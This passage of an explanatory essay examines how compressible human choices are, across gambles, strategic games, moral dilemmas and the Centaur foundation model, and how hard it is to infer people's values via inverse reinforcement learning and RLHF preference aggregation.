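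But these 24 displays vary much less than the settings in which people choose. All of them gave precise information about two attributes, and the choices had no real consequences. If the effect had to be estimated again in each new setting, a constant would save bits only after about 110 choices when the target's share is 60%, and after about 650 when it is 55%. For choices among tasted drinks or photographs, a model without the effect may be shorter and just as accurate.

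Real purchases offer suggestive evidence that preferences depend on the other options. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* finds that British wine buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, especially wines that were better and cheaper than a larger share of the alternatives. The bias was much weaker among people who bought wine often. However, a wine that is better and cheaper than many others is also likely to be good value in itself, and purchase records separate the effect of the other options from the effect of good value less cleanly than an experiment does.

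A model might be able to replace many separate constants with one measurable cause. Spektor and colleagues suggest that how precisely people perceive the options might explain the effects of layout, time pressure and experience together. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* proposes another cause. In its experiments, the attraction effect grew with the probability that the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people wanted. Either cause could make apparently fragile effects predictable, but a modeller would have to measure it in every setting.

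The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein take a third position, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Slovic argued that people who value two options equally tend to pick the one that is better on the more important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify. Simonson's results support the idea that people look for reasons, since the attraction effect was 38% larger among students who expected to justify their choices in class, though the compromise effect hardly changed.

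Constructed preferences can still be compressed if people build their answers by a short rule from things a researcher can record, because that rule can replace a list of stored values. Hong and colleagues' two groups came close to this, since one formula and a short addition described most of the predictable variation among people who saw the distributions. The gap between choosing and pricing is harder to compress because its direction differs between groups. Until someone finds out why, a model has to record the direction separately for each group.

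## Are choices in games, moral dilemmas and other tasks as regular?

Choices between gambles may be unusually regular, because a few numbers describe each gamble completely. In one study of strategic games and another of moral dilemmas, a model with at most 22 constants achieves about 86% of a neural network's improvement over guessing, although the studies measure improvement differently.

### Two-player games

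In a strategic game, each person's payoff depends on what the other person does. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 such games. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent and without feedback. In one game, the payoffs in points were:

| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
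|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 17 for you, 20 for them | 30 for you, 7 for them |
| You pick B | 34 for you, 2 for them | 15 for you, 2 for them |

A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and is almost indifferent between A, which averages 23.5 points, and B, which averages 24.5. A level-2 player expects the opponent to use level-1 reasoning. The opponent averages 11 points from C and 4.5 from D, so they will probably choose C, in which case B would give the level-2 player 34 points and A would give 17.

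The best short models combine a fixed level of reasoning with a softmax choice rule. Their constants set how consistently people choose, how consistently they expect the opponent to choose, and how much they dislike risk. The researchers also tested the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could gain by switching alone. The errors in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024).

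| Model | MSE | Completeness relative to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Level 1, fixed constants | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level 2, fixed constants | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Level 2, consistency varies by game | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Level and consistency vary by game | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

The Nash equilibrium has a larger error than guessing because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option. The 22% figure is the share of variance it explains, which is a different measure.

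These percentages treat the network as the ceiling, but the data also allow an estimate of the noise floor. Each person played a game only once, so the roughly 39 choices per game are independent. Sampling error then contributes about

(0.25 − 0.0875)/(38.7 − 1) ≈ 0.0043

On this scale, the network is about 96% complete and the level-2 model with fixed constants is about 83% complete. A perfect model would reduce the squared error for a single choice by a third, compared with about 15% in choices13k. Choices in these games are therefore easier to predict than choices between the gambles in choices13k, partly because many of the games have an option that pays more whatever the opponent does.

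Zhu and colleagues had a neural network set the constants separately for each game to find out what is lost by keeping them fixed. Varying only people's own consistency raised completeness from 86% to 94%. Also varying the consistency they expect from the opponent added two percentage points, and varying the level of reasoning added one more. So how reliably people act on their reasoning differs more between games than how deeply they reason, though depth may differ too.

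The result also held for new people. In a second experiment with 1,008 participants and 500 new games from the same generator, the level-2 model with fixed constants had an error of 0.0160, the most flexible version of the model had 0.0081, and the network had 0.0073.

The flexible versions are short only if a simple rule can replace the networks that set their constants. Zhu and colleagues looked for such a rule by regressing the fitted consistency on features of each game. People chose more consistently when an equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and less consistently when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or when each option was better against a different move by the opponent. But a formula with seven features explained only 33% of the variation in consistency, and the features explained only 2% of the variation in how consistently people expected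 opponents to choose. So most of what the networks learned about these constants still has no short description.

The researchers interpret the formula as a measure of a game's difficulty. In the second experiment, it correlated modestly with response times (0.23) and with people's uncertainty about their choices (0.24). But it may also reflect the size of the payoffs, which some of its features measure. If people judge one option's advantage over another relative to the amounts at stake, a softmax rule needs a lower consistency parameter in games with large payoffs, even if those games are no harder.

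### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions that were choices between two groups of pedestrians.

Their starting model gives each group a value and applies a softmax rule:

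v(group) = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group, and uᵢ is the value of saving one of them. There are 20 types, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. Each fₘ is 1 if moral rule m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is that rule's weight. The model began with two rules, a penalty if saving the group means swerving and another if the group is crossing illegally. Together with the 20 character values, this gave it 22 weights.

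A neural network predicted better than the model, so the model had to be missing something. The usual way to find missing terms is to look at the model's largest errors, but with millions of different dilemmas, many of those errors come from noise.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the model's predictions with the network's instead of with the observed rates. With enough training data, a network's predictions can be closer to the true rates than the observed rates are. They call the method scientific regret minimisation because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

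The model made its largest error on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people appeared to choose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and the observed rate in 44 similar dilemmas was 11–26%. Chance could not produce such a large difference with 649 independent answers, so the record is probably faulty. Adding a term to fit this result would have made the model worse.

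Many of the largest disagreements between the model and the network involved a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. The model often predicted that people would spare the animal, because the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between human and animal, but most people spared the human. The researchers therefore added a rule that favours humans over animals. They added another that favours the young over the old after finding a similar group of errors.

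The experiment's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas, including these two, so the researchers added the other four: sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and let each contrast depend on who was in the car's path and who was crossing legally. The table shows the results on held-out dilemmas. The bits per choice are converted from the paper's AIC scores, which measure fit with a small penalty for each parameter.

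| Model | Weights | Choices predicted | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 20 | 71.9% | 0.84 |
| Characters and two rules | 22 | 75.6% | 0.76 |
| With six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Final model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.72 |

The ceiling is at most 80.4%, the accuracy of a lookup table of the observed rates. It is probably lower, because the researchers scored the table on the same choices they used to build it.

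The final model matches the network with far fewer constants. It has 211, but only about 148 are independent, because three of the nine weights for each of its 21 contrasts are differences between the others. For example, the general preference for humans over animals (1.03) equals the weight when the humans are in the car's path (0.83) minus the weight when the animals are (−0.21), allowing for rounding. With 15 million choices, each weight takes about 12 bits to state, so the 126 independent weights added to the starting model take about 1,500 bits, and defining the contrasts takes perhaps 1,000 more. These additions shorten the description of the choices by about 580,000 bits.

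With this much data, almost any real effect is worth including, however small. The 22-weight model already achieves 86% of the network's saving.

The choice of terms matters more than their number. Agrawal and colleagues started with over 1,500 combinations of two or three of the original features and used a statistical procedure to discard the unhelpful ones. The resulting model kept 181 combinations and was 75.8% accurate, slightly less than the model with six contrasts and 28 weights. Expressing "humans against animals", which is one term to a person, takes a combination of at least 20 original features. The six-contrast model is therefore short partly because it uses concepts that people already have.

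Context also matters in moral choices. If each character had a fixed value, adding the same person to both groups should make no difference. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64% of people saved him over an old man. When each group also contained an adult man, only 52% saved the boy's group. When the boy's group was crossing legally, 88% saved it with or without the man. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but not an adult.

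They tested this and two other patterns in preregistered experiments with 2,086 people. In the clearest result, people saved criminals over dogs 9–24 percentage points less often than they saved other humans over dogs. The evidence on children is less clear. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but the table of results, as printed, shows them in the opposite direction, with people saving the child's group more often when an adult was present. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect was the opposite of the one predicted.

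### One model for 160 experiments

The models for games and moral dilemmas share the softmax rule but little else. Separate models for each kind of task add up to a long description, even if each model is short. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict choices in many tasks with a single model, Centaur.

Psych-101 is a dataset of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, including gambles, slot-machine games, memory tests and category learning. It contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original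 number.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood in nats, where lower is better and one bit is 0.693 nats. The first row covers new participants in the training experiments, and the other rows cover experiments not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Task-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
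| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the task-specific models in all but one experiment. On average, its predictions could be used to encode each choice in almost 0.2 fewer bits. It also predicted choices better than untuned Llama in tests on moral decisions and economic games.

Centaur had an advantage in the comparison with task-specific models, however, because it could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt to that person, while Binz and colleagues fitted each task-specific model with one set of constants for everyone. On choices13k, Centaur's predictions were better than the estimated noise ceiling when it had this history. Without the history, it only matched the task-specific model, at roughly half of the ceiling. Its better predictions on gambles thus seem to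 come mainly from information about the individual, including how that person had just answered the same problem, rather than from a better general rule for valuing gambles.

The third row of the table also reflects the rival model's weakness more than Centaur's ability. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10 nats, so the rival model's 0.98 is barely better than chance. The researchers had taken that model's constants from a similar task with two options.

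### From Centaur to a short rule

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a short rule. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each, which were either positive (1) or negative (0). The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices: people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The researchers then applied scientific regret minimisation, with Centaur as the reference, and examined ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but a better rating from a more reliable expert.

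They therefore replaced the either-or rule with an average:

v = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Here x₁ is the best expert's rating. The first part favours the better experts and the second counts all four equally. Suppose product A is rated 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B is rated 0, 1, 1, 1. B has more positive ratings, but A has the higher value if σ is above 0.8. When σ and a consistency parameter were fitted to each person, the formula had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

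So a model with 70 billion parameters had no advantage over a one-line formula in this task. But the researchers revised the formula after looking at choices by the same people whose choices they used to score it, so it still needs a test on new data. They conclude that people combine two rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. But the average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In this one, for example, x₁ has a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 1 − 0.5σ. The evidence shows that people's weights differ from the fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the original weighted-sum model, but not that people use two separate rules.

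### Prediction and simulation

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) questions whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes its own choices. The paper points out that a model can predict the next choice well simply by predicting that people will repeat their last one. When such a model plays by itself, it tends to keep making the same choice.

One test used two slot machines, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the probabilities swapped. Centaur predicted choices better than untuned Llama, but those choices came from a simple learning model, not people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted less clearly, and in some runs it never switched machines. In the Horizon Task, it did not reproduce how people's choices change with the number of rounds left. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data,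 a task-specific model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the Horizon Task. Its average reward was 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people did. The two results are compatible because a model can match people's average reward without matching how their choices change from round to round. Centaur therefore predicts the next choice well but is unreliable as a substitute for participants.

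*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the more theoretical concern that reproducing people's behaviour does not show that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also addresses the limits of treating prediction as explanation. This concern matters less for compressibility, since a short description of people's choices need not describe how people make them.

### Does Centaur use the task or only the history?

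Two other groups of critics reported that models like Centaur keep most of their accuracy when the prompt lacks the instructions or contains little more than past choices. If so, Centaur may have learned how people repeat their choices but little about how they respond to the options. Each group tested only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated the test with eight smaller models and 27 experiments in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, and measured how much of each model's improvement over chance remained with the reduced prompts.

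| Prompt | Improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| Without instructions | 84% |
| Options and feedback replaced by vague placeholders | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The models relied little on the instructions, which confirms part of the criticism, but they relied heavily on what people saw and what happened after they chose.

The negative values are a reason for caution, though. A model that only lacked information should do no worse than guessing. Scores below chance suggest that the models predicted poorly because the altered prompts were unlike anything in their training. A model trained from the start on past choices alone might predict much better.

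Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, found that a model can predict simulated people's choices well without seeing the rewards that drove them. The simulated people chose among four slot machines and, in one condition, relied entirely on past rewards. A Llama model trained with the rewards had a prediction loss of 0.392 nats, and one trained without them had a loss of 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing. Past choices carried most of the information because they were responses to past rewards.

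Xie also replaced each simulated person's rewards with someone else's. This raised the true rule's error by 2.07 nats but raised the error of the Llama model trained with rewards by only 0.19. A model can therefore depend much less on an input than the people it predicts do. Removing inputs shows what a particular model uses, so neither the critics' results nor Oh and Gobet's can settle how people make these choices.

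### Smaller models

Oh and Gobet also tested whether predicting these choices requires such a large model. They fine-tuned 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. The table shows some of the models' scores, in nats, for new participants in the training experiments. The adapter rank sets how many parameters fine-tuning can adjust.

| Model | Parameters | Adapter rank | Score |
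|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untuned | 0.6 billion | – | 0.731 |
| Qwen3, untuned | 14 billion | – | 0.647 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 64 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 64 | 0.520 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 8 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 8 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 4 | 0.516 |
| Centaur, reproduced | 70 billion | 8 | 0.524 |

A model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters predicted slightly better than Centaur did. The reproduced Centaur's score differs from the 0.44 above because Oh and Gobet gave each of 38 tasks equal weight. Fine-tuning improved the eight models in their main comparison by 0.188 nats on average, about ten times the gain from using the largest model in a family instead of the smallest.

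Model size mattered much more in 18 experiments outside the training data, where the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on the training experiments. An untuned Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 0.869, better than all but three of the 14 fine-tuned models. A larger model's general knowledge was therefore often more useful for a new task than what the smaller models learned from 160 experiments.

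### What model size measures

A model's parameter count is a poor measure of how complex people's preferences are. Most of Centaur's parameters were set by training on ordinary text, and they let it process the task description, as GPT-4o's parameters let it process gambles described in words.

The amount of data a model needs is more informative. Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times. The successive doublings lowered the error by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. With sequential coding that starts from the untuned model, the poorer early predictions would add roughly 200,000–300,000 bits over the whole dataset. Fine-tuning lowers the error by 0.138 nats, which would save about 2.1 million bits. These figures assume that the averages across tasks apply to every choice, but the saving should still exceed the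 added bits even if the estimates are considerably off.

By contrast, writing out Centaur's adapter would take about 1.7 billion bits, several thousand times as many as there are to learn about these choices. Even the smaller figure is an upper limit, because a short formula may express the same regularities, as one did for the expert ratings.

The similar scores of large and small models do not prove that the models have reached the noise floor. Oh and Gobet trained them all in much the same way, so they could all miss the same structure. Many of the experiments also test memory or learning, where a choice may reflect what someone remembers more than what they want.

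Each of Oh and Gobet's smaller training sets included all 160 experiments, so their results show how much a model gains from more people doing the same tasks, but not how much it gains from each new kind of task. Researchers could measure the gain from new tasks by training on 20, 40 and 80 experiments and testing on the rest. If a model needed fewer and fewer choices to learn each new task, this would suggest that choices in different domains share a common structure. If the number of choices it needed stayed constant, this would suggest that each domain needs its own description.

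## Can values be inferred from noisy, context-dependent choices?

A model can predict what people will do without identifying what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. A good model would predict the same outcome next time. But the student probably underestimated how long the work would take, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they enjoy losing sleep and missing deadlines.

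The difference matters most when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists could not extrapolate from past changes. Instead, they estimated what car buyers value and used the estimates to simulate the effects of lower tax rates. An AI system that acts for someone in a new situation has the same problem.

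### From choice rates to strength of preference

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers assume that a person's actions serve a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they look for the reward function that best explains those actions. They also need a model of how the person gets from rewards to actions, called a planner. A common choice is the softmax rule. For two options, with the consistency parameter set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use to train reward models on human comparisons. If P is the rate at which people choose A over B, the difference in value between the two is

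u(A) − u(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

In a softmax model, choosing A over B 60% of the time implies a utility difference of 0.41, and choosing it 90% of the time implies a difference of 2.20, a preference more than five times as strong. Someone who never chose the worse option would always pick A in both cases, so a learner would find out only which option they prefer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some problems a softmax chooser's behaviour identifies the reward function completely, while a perfect chooser's behaviour gives no information about it.

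*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for people who are still learning a task. A researcher who assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero can infer the preferred action in each situation, but nothing more. If the learner follows a softmax rule, the researcher can also bound the error in the estimate of the whole reward function.

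The inferred strengths depend on the assumptions about noise. Normally distributed noise gives nearly the same ratio as softmax, 5.1 instead of 5.4. Guessing makes a much bigger difference. If a fifth of all answers are random guesses, 90% is the highest rate that any preference can produce, so there is no upper limit on the ratio between the stronger preference and the weaker one. A low choice rate can also result from a hard question rather than a weak preference, since people's consistency varies from problem to problem.

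Economists use the same softmax formula but explain the noise differently. Rawat and Rust describe models in which people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random because the researcher does not know everything they know.

The method can work on a very large scale. According to Rawat and Rust, a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16–24%. But drivers know roads well and choose routes often, so their choices show their preferences more reliably than the missed deadline shows the student's.

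### A person who seems to like risk

Suppose someone values money linearly but overweights small probabilities. For a gamble with a single prize, let the weight on the probability of winning be

w(p) = √p / (√p + √(1 − p))

This is a special case of a formula that Chan and colleagues use to simulate people who misjudge their chances. The person treats a 10% probability as 25%, 50% as 50%, and 90% as 75%. They are therefore indifferent between 25 for sure and a 10% chance of 100, although the gamble's expected value is 10.

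Now suppose a learner assumes that people take probabilities at face value and have a utility curve of the form u(x) = x^a. To explain the indifference, it needs

25^a = 0.1 × 100^a, so a = ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66

An exponent above 1 means that each extra unit of money matters more than the one before, so the learner's estimate implies that this person likes risk. An assistant relying on this estimate would value a 50% chance of 100 at 66 and choose it over a sure 60. The person values that gamble at 50 and would rather have the 60.

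If every gamble had a prize of 100, a more flexible learner, with no fixed formula for the utility curve, could set u(25) = 0.1, u(50) = 0.5, u(75) = 0.9 and u(100) = 1, and fill in the points between them in the same way. It would then predict the person's valuations with zero held-out error, even though its account of the person's values would be wrong.

The learner's mistake becomes clear when the prize changes, because the person values a 10% chance of 50 at 12.5 but the learner predicts 18.7. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the related point that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. Passive observation cannot distinguish the two, so the system may have to change something and see how the user responds.

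### Any values can fit any behaviour

Some wrong explanations survive every such test. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a person's behaviour as

p(R) = π

A person's policy states what they would do in every situation, and a planner turns a reward function into a policy. Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output that policy regardless. An observer who knew what the person would do in every situation therefore still could not rule out any reward function.

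Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for having too many, also fails because some of the shortest pairs are absurd. All five pairs below produce the choices of the person who overweights small probabilities.

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| More money | Picks the best option, but overweights small probabilities |
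| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these choices |
| Making exactly these choices | Takes whatever is most rewarding at once |
| Avoiding exactly these choices | Takes whatever is least rewarding at once |
| Less money | Picks the worst option, and overweights small probabilities |

No pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π, since anyone who has the pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. The three middle pairs are close to this minimum, because a few instructions turn a description of π into any of them. The last pair is nearly the same length as the first, because it only reverses two signs.

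Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, but the proof does not show this. They argue that a sensible pair has to state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures, between people, and within one person when the order of questions changes.

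Compressible choices weaken this conjecture. If a short model such as BEAST describes people's choices, it already includes the size of each bias, but it doesn't label each part as a value or an error. BEAST has three biased sampling tools, so labelling them takes three bits. The sensible pair would then be barely longer than the absurd ones, at least for gambles and as long as no part mixes value and error.

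Simplicity is still not a good guide, because a near-tie cannot select the right pair. The near-tie does suggest that only a few bits of information may be missing, but they have to come from something other than the choices, however many choices there are. Picking a programming language in which the sensible pair is the shortest does not help, because whoever picks the language must already know which pair is sensible.

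### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking people what they want also requires such an assumption, because an answer is also behaviour. It is good evidence only if people mostly know what they want and answer sincerely.

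In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested several assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid with rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping into the wrong square. A neural network was trained to infer both how the simulated people planned and what the rewards were.

The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. This was not enough to infer the person's rewards, because someone who seeks rewards behaves exactly like someone who avoids their opposites. They therefore also assumed either that people plan almost optimally or that the learner already knew the rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. They built in the assumption of near-optimal planning by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

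The table shows the results for the simulated person who planned perfectly. The middle column is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The last column is the share of the person's actions that the model predicted after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume softmax choices | 73.9% | 59.8% |
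| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting from a perfect one | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted actions best inferred almost useless rewards, while the least accurate predictor inferred rewards best. Prediction scores were low partly because several actions were often equally good. Even so, this mismatch is strong evidence that how well a model predicts choices is a poor measure of whether it has found what someone values.

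The 2.6% is the same for all 12 types of simulated person. This suggests that the inferred rewards did not depend on the person, and that the planner contained all the information about behaviour. If so, training produced something close to the second pair in the earlier table, in which the person values nothing.

Averaged over all 12 types, learning the planner gave 86–90% of the maximum reward, compared with 80% for a network built on the assumption of softmax choices and 67% for one built on the assumption of perfect choices. The exact formula averaged only 72%, because it failed badly with some of the noisy people. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a mixture of learned and known biases. Better networks have probably made planners easier to learn since then, but they cannot separate the planner from the rewards without an assumption.

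### How wrong can the model of the chooser be?

Every model of human choice is partly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. In the example of the overweighted gamble, they do. If the person treated a 10% chance as 12%, the learner would infer an exponent of 1.09. At 16% it would infer 1.26, and at 25% it infers 1.66.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that things can go much worse. When actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small bias, placed at exactly the actions the learner observes, can push the squared error past half of its largest possible value. But they consider such a bias contrived, and prove a more reassuring result for smoother behaviour:

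average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, and c measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the reward parameters. The result assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action more attractive again. This condition often holds, but it fails in a simple navigation task in the paper.

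Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model of the players got closer to their real behaviour. This was an easy test, though, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) places no restrictions on the reward function. It finds that a learner that assumes softmax choices can have the wrong consistency parameter and still rank every policy correctly, because the error scales all differences in value by the same factor. Such a learner can also identify the best actions as long as people choose them more often than any others. A learner that assumes perfect choices lacks this tolerance for error.

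Values are harder to infer from plans that extend over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce the same behaviour, even under a correct softmax model. Suppose someone gains 95 on entering a room and loses 100 on leaving it one step later. If they weight each step at 0.95 times the one before, the gain and the loss cancel, and neither affects what they do. At 0.96, the two add up to a loss of 1, or 1,000 if both payoffs were a thousand times larger.

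A learner that is slightly wrong about this discount factor can therefore be very wrong about the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to an inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

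They also prove that small changes in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, under a softmax model, choosing an option 50.25% of the time implies the opposite preference from choosing it 49.75% of the time. Their measure of distance ignores how strong a preference is, which may exaggerate the danger, since choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal options does the person little harm. But a strong preference and a lot of noise can produce the same choice rates, so a learner cannot assume that a mistake would do little harm.

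The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in how many reward functions they allow. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid some of their worst cases, if it still contained the true reward function. One-off gambles involve no discounting, and their outcomes are amounts of money, which most people prefer to be larger. Inferring values from them is therefore closer to Hong and colleagues' case than inferring values from long plans.

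### When mistakes are informative

Some biases make a person's values easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four combinations of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged in much the same way whatever their preferences were, but when they planned three steps ahead, they went off the road to overtake only if speed mattered enough to them.

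Identifying one of four equally likely combinations takes two bits of information. Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead gave 1.0 bit, compared with 0.8 bits for the driver who planned five steps ahead and less than 0.01 bits for the one who planned seven. In simpler simulated tasks, every kind of bias except one modelled on loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfect planning.

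A learner benefits from a person's bias only if it knows which bias it is. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the learner's inferences were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough for good inferences, even when the learner misjudged the bias's strength. These tests needed simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function.

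More recent work applies the idea to the comparisons used to train language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that assume lower consistency for every answer in a situation where bias is likely, because they also give less weight to people who avoided the bias. The paper argues for adjusting the assumed consistency for each answer instead, which still requires someone to decide which answers count as biased.

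### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers usually combine comparisons from many people, who may differ in ways the data do not record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, such as who is choosing, which instructions they followed, or any passing influence on their judgement.

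A softmax learner given unlimited comparisons between random pairs of options provably ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats another option picked at random.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like brief answers, 40% like detailed ones, and nobody makes mistakes when choosing. They compare a brief answer, a detailed answer, and the same detailed answer with typos.

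| | Brief | Detailed | Detailed with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among the 60% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank among the 40% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Share who prefer it to brief | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share who prefer it to detailed | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share who prefer it to detailed with typos | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda count (average of the shares) | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward, although most users prefer the brief one to both alternatives. The fitted softmax model predicts that 58% of users will choose the detailed answer over the brief one, but only 40% do. The brief answer would have won without the version with typos, which everyone considers worse than the detailed answer. The result resembles the attraction effect, but the learning method alone causes it, and no user's preferences have changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity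 to similar options among the known weaknesses of the Borda count.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the answer with typos to the clean detailed one, the detailed answer's score would fall to 40% and the brief answer would win.

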